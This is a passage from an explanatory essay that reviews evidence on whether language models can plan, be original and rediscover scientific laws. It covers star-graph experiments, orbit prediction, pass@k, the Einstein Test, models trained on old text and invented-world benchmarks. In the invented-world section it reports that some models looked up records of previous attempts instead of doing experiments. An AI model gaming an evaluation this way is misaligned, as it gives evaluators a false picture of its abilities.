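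Even a machine that copied a brain could work without such predictions. A simulation of the atmosphere diverges from the real weather within a few weeks because small errors grow, but it still produces realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original and still think well.

Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith often limit their claims to "known" or "existing" mathematics, which leaves open the possibility that someone will invent a better kind. This shows that they haven't proved AGI impossible, but it is no reason to expect the new mathematics. His point about simulation is stronger, because their argument fails if there is any route to AGI other than emulating a brain. They could still insist that whatever does the thinking must itself be a complex system, and Rapaport regards that as the real question.

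Landgrebe and Smith also call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, a claim that language models have since made harder to defend. Models trained on samples of text now converse fluently on almost any subject, so Landgrebe and Smith must either deny that this is mastery or accept that mastery is not sufficient. They could reasonably deny it, given how models still fail, but they would then need to say what a machine would have to do in conversation to show mastery.

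### Gödel's theorem

An older argument that AGI is impossible comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some true statement unproved. For such a system F, he constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so that G is false, contradicting itself. Since F is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

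The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later Roger Penrose argued that this shows a difference between minds and machines. They said that a machine that reasons by the rules of F can't prove G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true. Penrose suggested that quantum processes in the brain make this possible.

The standard reply is that the mathematician has proved only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove the same conditional. To know that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent. If F contains the rules of her own reasoning, that means knowing that her reasoning never leads to a contradiction, which nobody knows about themselves. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms he proposed as a foundation for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. Penrose answers that mathematicians find and correct such mistakes.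 They do, but that doesn't prove that their reasoning is consistent, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out that human reasoning is a computer program whose consistency people can't establish.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies the theorem to language models. It argues that a model combined with a proof checker will always leave some statements undecided, but it concedes that the same limit applies to people if human reasoning is a finite system of rules. In that case, an AGI would not have to escape the limit, because it only has to do what people can do.

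## What controlled experiments show about next-token training

Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible or inevitable, so much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions: whether next-token training prevents a model from planning and being original, whether models have already produced new explanations, and whether data, computing power and electricity will last long enough. Researchers can study the first question by training small models on artificial tasks, where they know every example the model has seen and can change the training method while keeping everything else the same.

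### The first step of a route

Suppose two roads lead out of town 4. One goes through towns 9 and 2 to town 6, and the other goes through towns 1 and 8 to town 3. A model reads the six stretches of road in random order (8→3, 4→9, 2→6, 1→8, 9→2, 4→1), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 3. It has to write the route 4, 1, 8, 3. This is easy if you work backwards, because only 8 leads to 3, only 1 leads to 8, and only 4 leads to 1.

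In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used larger versions of this puzzle, called star graphs because every road starts at the same centre. They trained several models on 200,000 random examples and tested them on new ones of the same shape. GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, found the right route about half the time with two roads, a fifth of the time with five, and a tenth of the time with ten, no better than choosing a road at random. Mamba, a model with a different architecture, did no better.

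The trouble comes from teacher-forcing, the practice of giving a model all the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. After "4, 1", the model can find 8 by looking up the only road out of 1. After "4, 1, 8", it can find 3 in the same way, without considering the goal. Only the first choice, between 1 and 9, requires it to find the route. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

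Once the model has learned the shortcut, its loss on the later towns is almost zero, and it can improve only on the first town. With five roads, choosing at random gives a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. To do better, the model has to discover the entire backward search at once, because a search with one wrong operation ends in the wrong place and predicts the first town no better than chance. If there were ten possible operations at each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations would work, and the loss would be no lower for a nearly correct combination than for any other wrong one. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) compares this to learning parity (whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones) and concludes that finding the right route is at least as hard.

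Two checks support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started GPT-2 Large down a random road, it followed that road to the end more than 99% of the time on graphs with up to ten roads, whether or not the road led to the goal. When they trained the model to predict only the first town, it still did no better than chance. The first step is therefore hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut removes training signal from the later steps that could have helped the model learn it.

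They then changed the training in two ways. In one, the model wrote the route backwards, from the goal to the start. In the other, called teacherless training, they replaced the correct answer in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every town from the map alone. The table shows GPT-2 Large's accuracy.

| Roads | Towns on each road, counting the centre | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Route reversed |
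|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

During teacherless training on one of these graphs, the model learned the later towns first and worked back toward the start. But models are harder to train this way. A much smaller model solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none.

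### Learning a plan and carrying it out

LeCun's formula describes how small errors add up as a model writes, even if it predicts each token fairly well. On star graphs, the model instead goes wrong at the first step and rarely afterwards. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small model the correct first town, it followed routes of up to 40 towns with hardly any loss of accuracy. The model that learned reversed routes also writes one token at a time and almost always succeeds, so writing that way doesn't cause the failure.

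A program that detects errors and backtracks can help a model that knows the right plan but makes mistakes carrying it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it can't recover a plan the model never learned. The program could still find one by trial and error. With five roads to choose from, it would need to check five guesses on average. But if a task required ten such choices in a row, and the program could check only the finished result, it would need to check about 5^10 guesses, or nearly ten million.

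A simpler remedy is to let the model write out the backward search before it gives the route. This agrees with Malach's theorem, because the text then contains the steps. Reasoning models can write such steps, and a 2026 model with tools could solve the puzzle with a few lines of code. But someone or something still has to discover that working backwards is the easy way, and for many tasks the training text doesn't include how the author planned the result.

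Fiction may be one of those tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which the hero's friend turns against him and later proves to be a double agent. The writer has to decide that the friend is a double agent before writing the betrayal. A model in training reads the betrayal first, so it can learn to predict the explanation from the events without learning to plan the events around an explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that such a model would write arbitrary twists and improvise reasons for them afterwards, but they did not test this.

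Other researchers have confirmed the failure but found exceptions. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) repeated the test on four star graphs, and next-token training did poorly on all of them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found that models can learn the task with teacher-forcing in altered settings, and that part of the difficulty comes from how the puzzle is represented. Results improved when the training data included the same map with several goals. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still attributes the failure to the next-token objective, because a simple change to predict several tokens makes the task learnable. But it also describes the star graph as a textbook adversarial example, meaning that the puzzle was built to make this kind of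 training fail, so results on it don't show how often ordinary text has the same effect.

Developers can train language models to predict several tokens at once. Teacherless training changes only the model's input. Other methods add a small block to the network for each additional token predicted. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) tested several of these methods on star graphs, including one that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. If next-token prediction turns out to limit large models, developers could change the training objective and keep most of the rest of the design.

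### Measuring originality

The star-graph task has one right answer, so it tests planning but not originality. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four tasks with many right answers, in which a model has to produce valid examples it has never seen. The tasks are based on two kinds of creativity described by the philosopher Margaret Boden: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways and exploring what a set of rules allows.

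Two of the tasks involve finding connections. In the first, the researchers invent many families and show the model triplets, each made up of two siblings and their parent. The model never sees the complete family tree, but it can learn the links from the triplets and then name pairs of siblings it has not seen together. The researchers compare this to the joke that spies wear sneakers, which works because one word connects two seemingly unrelated subjects. In the second task, the model has to name three points in a network that are all linked to one another.

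In the other two tasks, the model constructs a pattern by writing a list of links in scrambled order, such as 3–7, 5–3, 7–5. In one task the links must form a single closed loop when rearranged, and in the other they must form a line. An answer with different numbers doesn't count as new unless the links are also scrambled in a new order.

The originality score is

score = (distinct outputs that are valid and not in the training data) / (all outputs)

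Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 break the rules, 400 are copies of training examples, and another 100 are repeats. The remaining 200 count, so the score is 20%.

In the sibling task, a shortcut again interferes with learning. The natural method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children, but the parent comes last in each triplet. When the model predicts the parent during training, it has already read both children and only has to look up whose they are, so it doesn't learn to choose the parent first. It has to learn directly which children are siblings, and there are many more sibling pairs than parent-child links. With 100 parents who have 20 children each, there are 2,000 links but around 40,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

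Nagarajan and colleagues predicted from this that next-token training would need more data, though it wouldn't fail completely as it does on star graphs. They tested this on Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, by comparing next-token training with a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. Even with a learning rate chosen to favour next-token training, the mixture scored higher on all four tasks, and nearly five times as high on the two that involve finding connections. Low scores were almost always due mainly to models copying their training data, which Gemma did much less after the mixed training.

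They also tested a diffusion model, which starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, so it can produce the end of a sequence before the beginning. It scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. Both models had fewer than 100 million weights, and at that size teacherless training helped much less or not at all.

### Randomness before the first word

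To produce original work, a model also needs a source of variety. A language model normally gets it from randomness in the choice of each token, so it may have to choose the first word before the whole answer is settled. Nagarajan and colleagues instead put the randomness at the beginning. During training, they placed a meaningless random string before each example, and they gave the model a new string whenever they wanted a new output.

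With these strings, models produced varied and original outputs even when the software always picked the most probable token. Using the strings matched or beat choosing tokens at random, and longer strings worked better. Without the strings, Gemma scored almost zero even though it chose tokens at random, because it kept producing much the same output.

It isn't clear why this works, since the strings have nothing to do with the examples. The researchers suggest that a string may let the model settle on one idea at the start and work it out, instead of keeping many ideas open and calculating each token's probability across all of them. Part of the advantage in their smaller models depended on a standard setting that limits the choice of token to the 50 most probable, and diffusion models didn't benefit from the strings. But the experiment shows that a lack of variety in a model's outputs can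 come from how people sample them as well as from what the model has learned.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that a model can learn to predict its training text without learning the process that produced it. GPT-2 Large reached perfect accuracy on its training routes but did not learn to find new ones. The experiments also show that not every such failure comes from too little data, because the shortcut would fit an unlimited supply of star graphs just as well.

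These experiments are much weaker evidence about what frontier models can't do. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text. Large models are also trained on many texts that help with planning, such as solutions that work backwards or outlines that come before the finished essay. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a minimal task will also fail on more complex ones. That is plausible if the model and its training stay the same, but frontier models differ from GPT-2 in both.

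The evidence from realistic text is weak so far. Nagarajan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. Teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at the same quality on one collection of articles, but the gain wasn't always noticeable on another. They did not test reinforcement learning or written reasoning, and they point out that those methods aim to improve a single answer, which may not make a set of answers more varied.

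The tasks also cover only a modest kind of originality. A new pair of siblings follows the same pattern as the old ones, and a few lines of code could list every pair. Zahavy thinks language models can't invent a cause that nobody has words for, and none of the tasks requires that. Success on them would therefore be only weak evidence of explanatory creativity, though failure would be a bad sign.

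### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A more direct test is whether a model that predicts events well has learned the law behind them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and his rules predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on other objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether next-token training would take a model from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the force that explains them, as Newton did.

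They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. Each token gave one coordinate, rounded to one of 7,000 values. A model with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. On systems it hadn't seen, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

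Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton's law,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. If the model already used something like this law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers also had a program search for a formula that would reproduce the model's predictions on five different samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law all five times.

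The researchers found a similar result in models trained on the board game Othello. The models' top predicted moves were legal more than 99% of the time, but when the researchers had one model reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves available. The model had kept the information that mattered for predicting the next token but lost some other details of the board.

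One objection to the orbit experiment is that the data may not contain enough information to determine the force. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but because all bodies fall alike, a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and no learner could work it out from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly met this objection by supplying two true force values from each test orbit, which left distance as the only thing that varied. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. That model did no better, and the search gave F ∝ m₁/e^r.

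A stronger objection is that they turned positions into tokens without indicating which positions were close together. To an untrained model, each of the 7,000 values is a separate symbol, and nothing shows that 3,500 is next to 3,501. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained model and found that it had learned only a rough map of space. The best straight-line fit accounted for 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and small distances were badly distorted. Without accurate distances, the model can't use Newton's law of gravity, which depends on the square of the distance.

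Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training prevented this, and the models then predicted better than ones that used tokens. But they still hadn't learned Newton's law. A model given the last 100 positions described the orbit as Kepler did, by the size and shape of its ellipse. It represented these almost perfectly, and the gravitational force less precisely.

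The force appeared when the researchers let the model see only the last two positions. The reason is that over a short time step t,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t²

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but a learner that can work out the gravitational acceleration can use them to predict the next position. When models were given only two positions, their internal values matched the true force with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. When they were given 100, R² was about 0.9.

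This result weakens the claim that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can't find such a law, but it doesn't show that they would find it unaided. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they knew to look for force inside the model. The model never wrote out an equation. Liu and colleagues also used a different test from Vafa and colleagues, who argue that finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it when it learns something new.

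The Keplerian model also predicted better than the Newtonian one, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. The model with the lower loss therefore lacked the deeper explanation, which is a problem for Sutskever's argument that better prediction means better understanding. His defenders can reply that the data were too narrow. The simulations left out the pull of the planets on one another, so ellipses described every orbit completely, and a force law could not have predicted the orbits any better. They can argue that if the training data had included falling apples, tides and planets that disturb each other's paths, a single law would have replaced many separate rules, but neither experiment tested this.

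Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data surely included Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and it measured whether a model recognises a law from its training data, not whether it can discover one. Even so, it shows that a model can be trained on an explanation and still not use it where it applies.

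### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Most of these experiments study only learning from examples. The best models of 2026 were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which could add new abilities or merely make existing ones more reliable.

Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. They let a model answer each problem k times and count the problem as solved if at least one answer is right. If each attempt has a probability p of success, then

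pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving either of two problems on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning raises its chance on the first to 90% but reduces its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%, which looks like a large gain in ability. With 128 attempts (k = 128), the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained one solves only the first.

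In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given only one or a few attempts at a problem, but that the originals caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for several families of open models, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. With models of 32 billion weights, the original solved about 9% more of one set of mathematics problems when each model had 128 attempts per problem. They also found that the original models already gave reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. They concluded that the training had made good reasoning easier to obtain but had not created new kinds of it.

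With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success. To check this, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is much less likely to work in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

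A higher pass@k is of limited use to someone who can't tell which of the 128 answers is right. There is also no clear line between an ability that a model lacks and one that it almost never shows. Yue and colleagues note that random tokens would eventually produce any solution, so they limited k to realistic numbers. Suppose a task needs two skills, and the original model manages each 1% of the time. It succeeds at the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning on simpler tasks raises each skill to 90%, the model succeeds 81% of the time. Training has only strengthened existing skills, but the model now usually completes a task that it almost never completed before.

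Longer training has given different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They trained it for more than 2,000 steps, compared with 832 for one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested. The Nvidia model beat its starting version at many values of k, and it solved some problems that the starting version failed on every attempt. The starting version had already learned from a stronger model's answers, but that doesn't explain the gain, because both versions had this advantage.

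*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question, for training that follows a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. Reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed occasionally on a hard problem, and practice on easier problems that use the same steps may make that possible.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and suggested more training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as improvements. They also found that a model can gain new kinds of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's answers, but this does not explain how the stronger model acquired them. The results are compatible if short training mainly makes existing solutions more reliable, while longer or better-ordered training combines them into new ones.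 But pass@k can be measured only where someone can check hundreds of answers to each problem, so nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles. Very little of it concerns explaining why something happens.

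## Whether a model can rediscover science it has not read

It is hard to test whether a model can explain something new when it has read much of what people have written. One solution is to train a model only on old text and see whether it finds an explanation that people reached later. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), developers would give a machine everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis predicts that a system will pass within a decade.

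General relativity is a hard case because, as Zahavy argues, Newton's theory left a learner almost no errors to correct. But a 1911 cutoff makes it easier, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. A model trained on a complete library of 1911 would therefore have read about the jump that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. It would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations, which took Einstein four more years. A test of the jump itself would have to use only text from before 1907.

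### The Einstein Test

David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a fuller procedure, called the Einstein Test, in May 2026. Developers first submit the design of their system and its training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it, and the system may learn only from that material. The testers tell the system which problems troubled scientists at the time. For special relativity, they might ask it to explain the behaviour of light. The system can request experiments, and a team of experts supplies the results of any that people could have done in that period. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

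The committee chooses the breakthrough after the developers have submitted their system, so the developers can't tune it to find relativity, as they could in Hassabis's version. Testing the system on several breakthroughs would also make a lucky pass less likely, though Benrimoh and Harel's group leaves open how many it should have to reproduce. The procedure is expensive because every new cutoff date requires training a model from scratch. A system that passed could then take a second kind of test, in which it gets all of today's knowledge and has to produce a new breakthrough.

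### A test that almost everyone would fail

NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk objected that Einstein was an exception among humans, so Hassabis's proposed test defines superintelligence, not AGI. He is right that we would learn very little from a failure. Suppose a machine that explains things as well as a typical physicist has a 1% chance of passing, and a machine that can't form new explanations has a 0.01% chance. A pass would multiply the odds that a machine has the physicist's ability by 100, but a failure would reduce them by only about 1%.

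Failure would be more informative if models were tested on less famous discoveries. If a model could not find even the modest results that ordinary researchers published in the year after its cutoff, this would be evidence against its ability to make discoveries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest testing models on later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935 and a photocopying process patented in 1942. An earlier proposal, *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024), would count an agent as a scientist if it completed the test without human help. It discusses the vibrating string, a problem that drove the development of differential equations.

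### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla tried a small version of the experiment in his project Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and prompted it with the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. The model is too weak for its answers to settle much. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models of this kind on hard multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing scores about 25%. It also tested them on events before each model's cutoff. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and added something correct that wasn't in the question.

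| Model | Text ends | Weights | Training text | School science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 35.6% | 34.5% |

The science scores come from the pretrained models, and the event scores come from versions trained further to answer questions. On the same science questions, GPT-2 XL (2019) scored 28.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with 4 billion weights, scored 51.6%. Modern wording probably lowers the scores of the models trained on old text by a few points. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in 19th-century prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0% and GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%.

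Levine and colleagues, who built Talkie, have so far tested it on easier tasks than discovery. They measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, with the decline steepest for the 1950s and 1960s and levelling off after that. They also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. Each model got 100 attempts at every problem, and models of the same design trained on web text did far better. The only correct programs from the models trained on old text were one line long or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

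That is a modest success, but Talkie could hardly have remembered the answer. Levine and colleagues repeat Hassabis's question about general relativity, but they report no attempt to answer it. In April 2026 they planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer. They also estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed Talkie, with 13 billion weights, among the largest models of its kind.

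### Too little text and too much hindsight

If one of these models failed the Einstein Test, we could not conclude that language models in general would fail. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as much text as Hla used. Old text is also harder to learn from, because software makes many mistakes reading it from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%. Talkie's later training also taught it to follow instructions and converse, but not to reason at length the way the best models of 2026 do.

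A success would also be suspect, because later knowledge gets into the training text. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and describe laws he signed. It can also describe the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text with a program meant to detect anachronisms, but it missed some. Sources of these anachronisms include modern footnotes and introductions in old books, and misdated documents.

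Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM's training had leaked information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to the library catalogue, which had dated some serials by the year the series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter. None of the old-text models they tested, including Talkie, correctly recalled more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff, or 0.9% under a looser standard. But these low averages don't rule out a leak that matters for a test on relativity. Scientific journals are long-running serials, so the same dating error could let in later volumes, and a single article might be enough to spoil the test.

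Later training can also add modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version spoke in lists after this training. GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from text that modern models had written without limits on their wording, so if it wrote something that sounded like Einstein, the idea might have come from that text. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by building TypewriterLM's training answers only from words in the historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the", though a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

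### Prompts that point towards the answer

Hla's prompts introduce another kind of hindsight. Physicists in 1900 faced many unexplained results and did not know which ones would overturn physics. A prompt that lists only the observations behind relativity gives the model part of the discovery by picking out the results that mattered. Benrimoh and Harel's group warns that testers' guidance could contain a "guiding hand" of this sort.

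Even the right observations were not enough to determine the theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether and assumed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten by just enough to cancel the expected signal. A model that gave Lorentz's answer would have reasoned as well as some of the best physicists of the time.

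Testers also have to report every answer. If a prompt leaves ten plausible hypotheses, one of them correct, and a model chooses among them at random, about ten of every 100 answers will be right. If the testers published only those ten, the model would appear able to discover the correct hypothesis.

### Disguising what modern models know

Modern models are much more capable, even on questions about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. But modern models were trained on text that includes the answers. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove what it knows.

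Researchers can instead disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of a model with 20 billion weights on three historical cases and two invented ones. In each case, the model had to identify which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence and which merely patched the old view. It chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time when the researchers replaced them, which is no better than chance. This suggests it was mostly remembering. However, it was right every time about relativity against Lorentz's ether, even with the names replaced. It may have recognised the case or judged it correctly without recognising it, and five cases are too few to tell which.

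*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to research problems. Its original abstract describes recasting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, but the later, larger version uses 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. One model rewrites each paper's abstract as a problem that doesn't give away the solution, and another proposes a solution and revises it after criticism. The best set-up produced a feasible and complete solution to 74% of the problems, according to a model acting as judge, but matched the published solution on only 19%.

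Mishra and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models solve problems instead of recalling answers. But nobody built or tested the proposals, so some of them may not work. In a separate comparison on newer papers, 20 AI researchers were asked whether the model's solution or the published one better solved the problem. Excluding ties, they chose the model's 73.5% of the time. They often disagreed with one another, and they too judged the ideas only from written descriptions.

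One of the models' failures involved a paper that sped up AI agents with a technique from computer processors, which start on a likely next step before it is certain to be needed. The models instead proposed two standard remedies, storing earlier results and compiling the code more efficiently. They did better when the solution extended familiar methods within the field. This pattern resembles the limit critics describe, though the problems come from machine learning, a subject covered heavily in the models' training data.

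### Worlds with invented laws

If researchers invent the rules of a simulated world, a model can't have read them. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) did this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. They built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five rules that would be wrong on Earth. They keep the rules secret so future models can't learn them in training.

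Their program, Albert, has a language model explore the world with three to six instruments, propose competing hypotheses, choose one to test, and carry out the experiment. When the records get too long, the model condenses them into notes. The cycle repeats until the model submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, and some rules there were not found by any model that Rowstron and Chadha tried. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

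The scoring is generous in some ways. It keeps the best of three runs and doesn't penalise false rules, so a model that finds three rules and invents two more scores the same as one that finds only the three. But it gives no credit for a partly correct rule. In early runs, some models looked for the records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run. They worry that worlds built with the help of language models might favour language models.

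A companion benchmark, Alloy, tests whether a model can find a good material rather than a law. The model mixes 40 compounds, receives noisy measurements, and is penalised for each experiment after the first 15. Letting models write their own code did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4, and Gemini models often wrote searches too large to finish. These failures show poor judgement about resources, which would also matter in a real laboratory, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can explain anything.

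*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) presents a larger test, with 80 simulated systems and newer models. In one system, two populations appear to compete because each uses up a hidden resource that feeds the other. The model has a limited budget for experiments. It must infer which hidden quantities exist and write equations for them, and a separate program fits the numbers. The model passes if its equations predict new situations, such as extreme conditions and much longer runs.

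GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24 each. On the 64 systems without random behaviour, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while conventional equation-finding programs and neural networks together solved 14. So the best of these models can learn to predict systems they have never read about, and do it much better than older methods.

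In 55% of the unsuccessful investigations, the model had gathered enough evidence but didn't find the right theory. The true equations, with their numbers left blank, could be fitted to its experimental data from a random start and would pass. One DeepSeek model revised its equations for an ecology system, which reduced the error on its own data by 76% but raised the error on new situations from 0.29 to 126. Models also tried to explain measurements that were pure noise or copies of other signals, although they had been told that some might be uninformative.

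Ji and colleagues' test also has two limits as a measure of explanatory creativity. All the true equations use a fixed set of mathematical forms that the model is given at the start, so it never has to invent a concept that nobody has words for. And a model can pass with the wrong explanation. GPT-6 Astra counted as solving the system with two hidden resources because its predictions were accurate enough, although its equations were wrong about which population used up which resource.

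### What would count as a convincing pass

A convincing test with old text would need a model that already understands the physics of its period. Testers could check this with problems from examination papers of the time. Without that check, a failure to rediscover a result might only mean that the model can't do algebra. The training text would also have to be open so that outsiders could search it for later physics, and the further training would need the same scrutiny.

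The testers should fix the prompts in advance, publish every answer, and include puzzles that existing theory can solve. For example, the right response to the irregular motion of Uranus was to keep Newton's theory and propose another planet. A model that proposed new physics for every puzzle would get this one wrong, even though it would get relativity right.

Ideally, the model would also find the puzzle for itself. In 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggested testing whether models ask the right questions about a recent discovery they can't know about. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) ran a similar test in astronomy, checking whether astronomers later pursued the questions a computer had generated. Simply prompting a language model didn't reliably produce such questions, and a program without a language model was better at finding questions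 that later research resolved. The experiment covered one family of models and one way of prompting, so better systems might do well.

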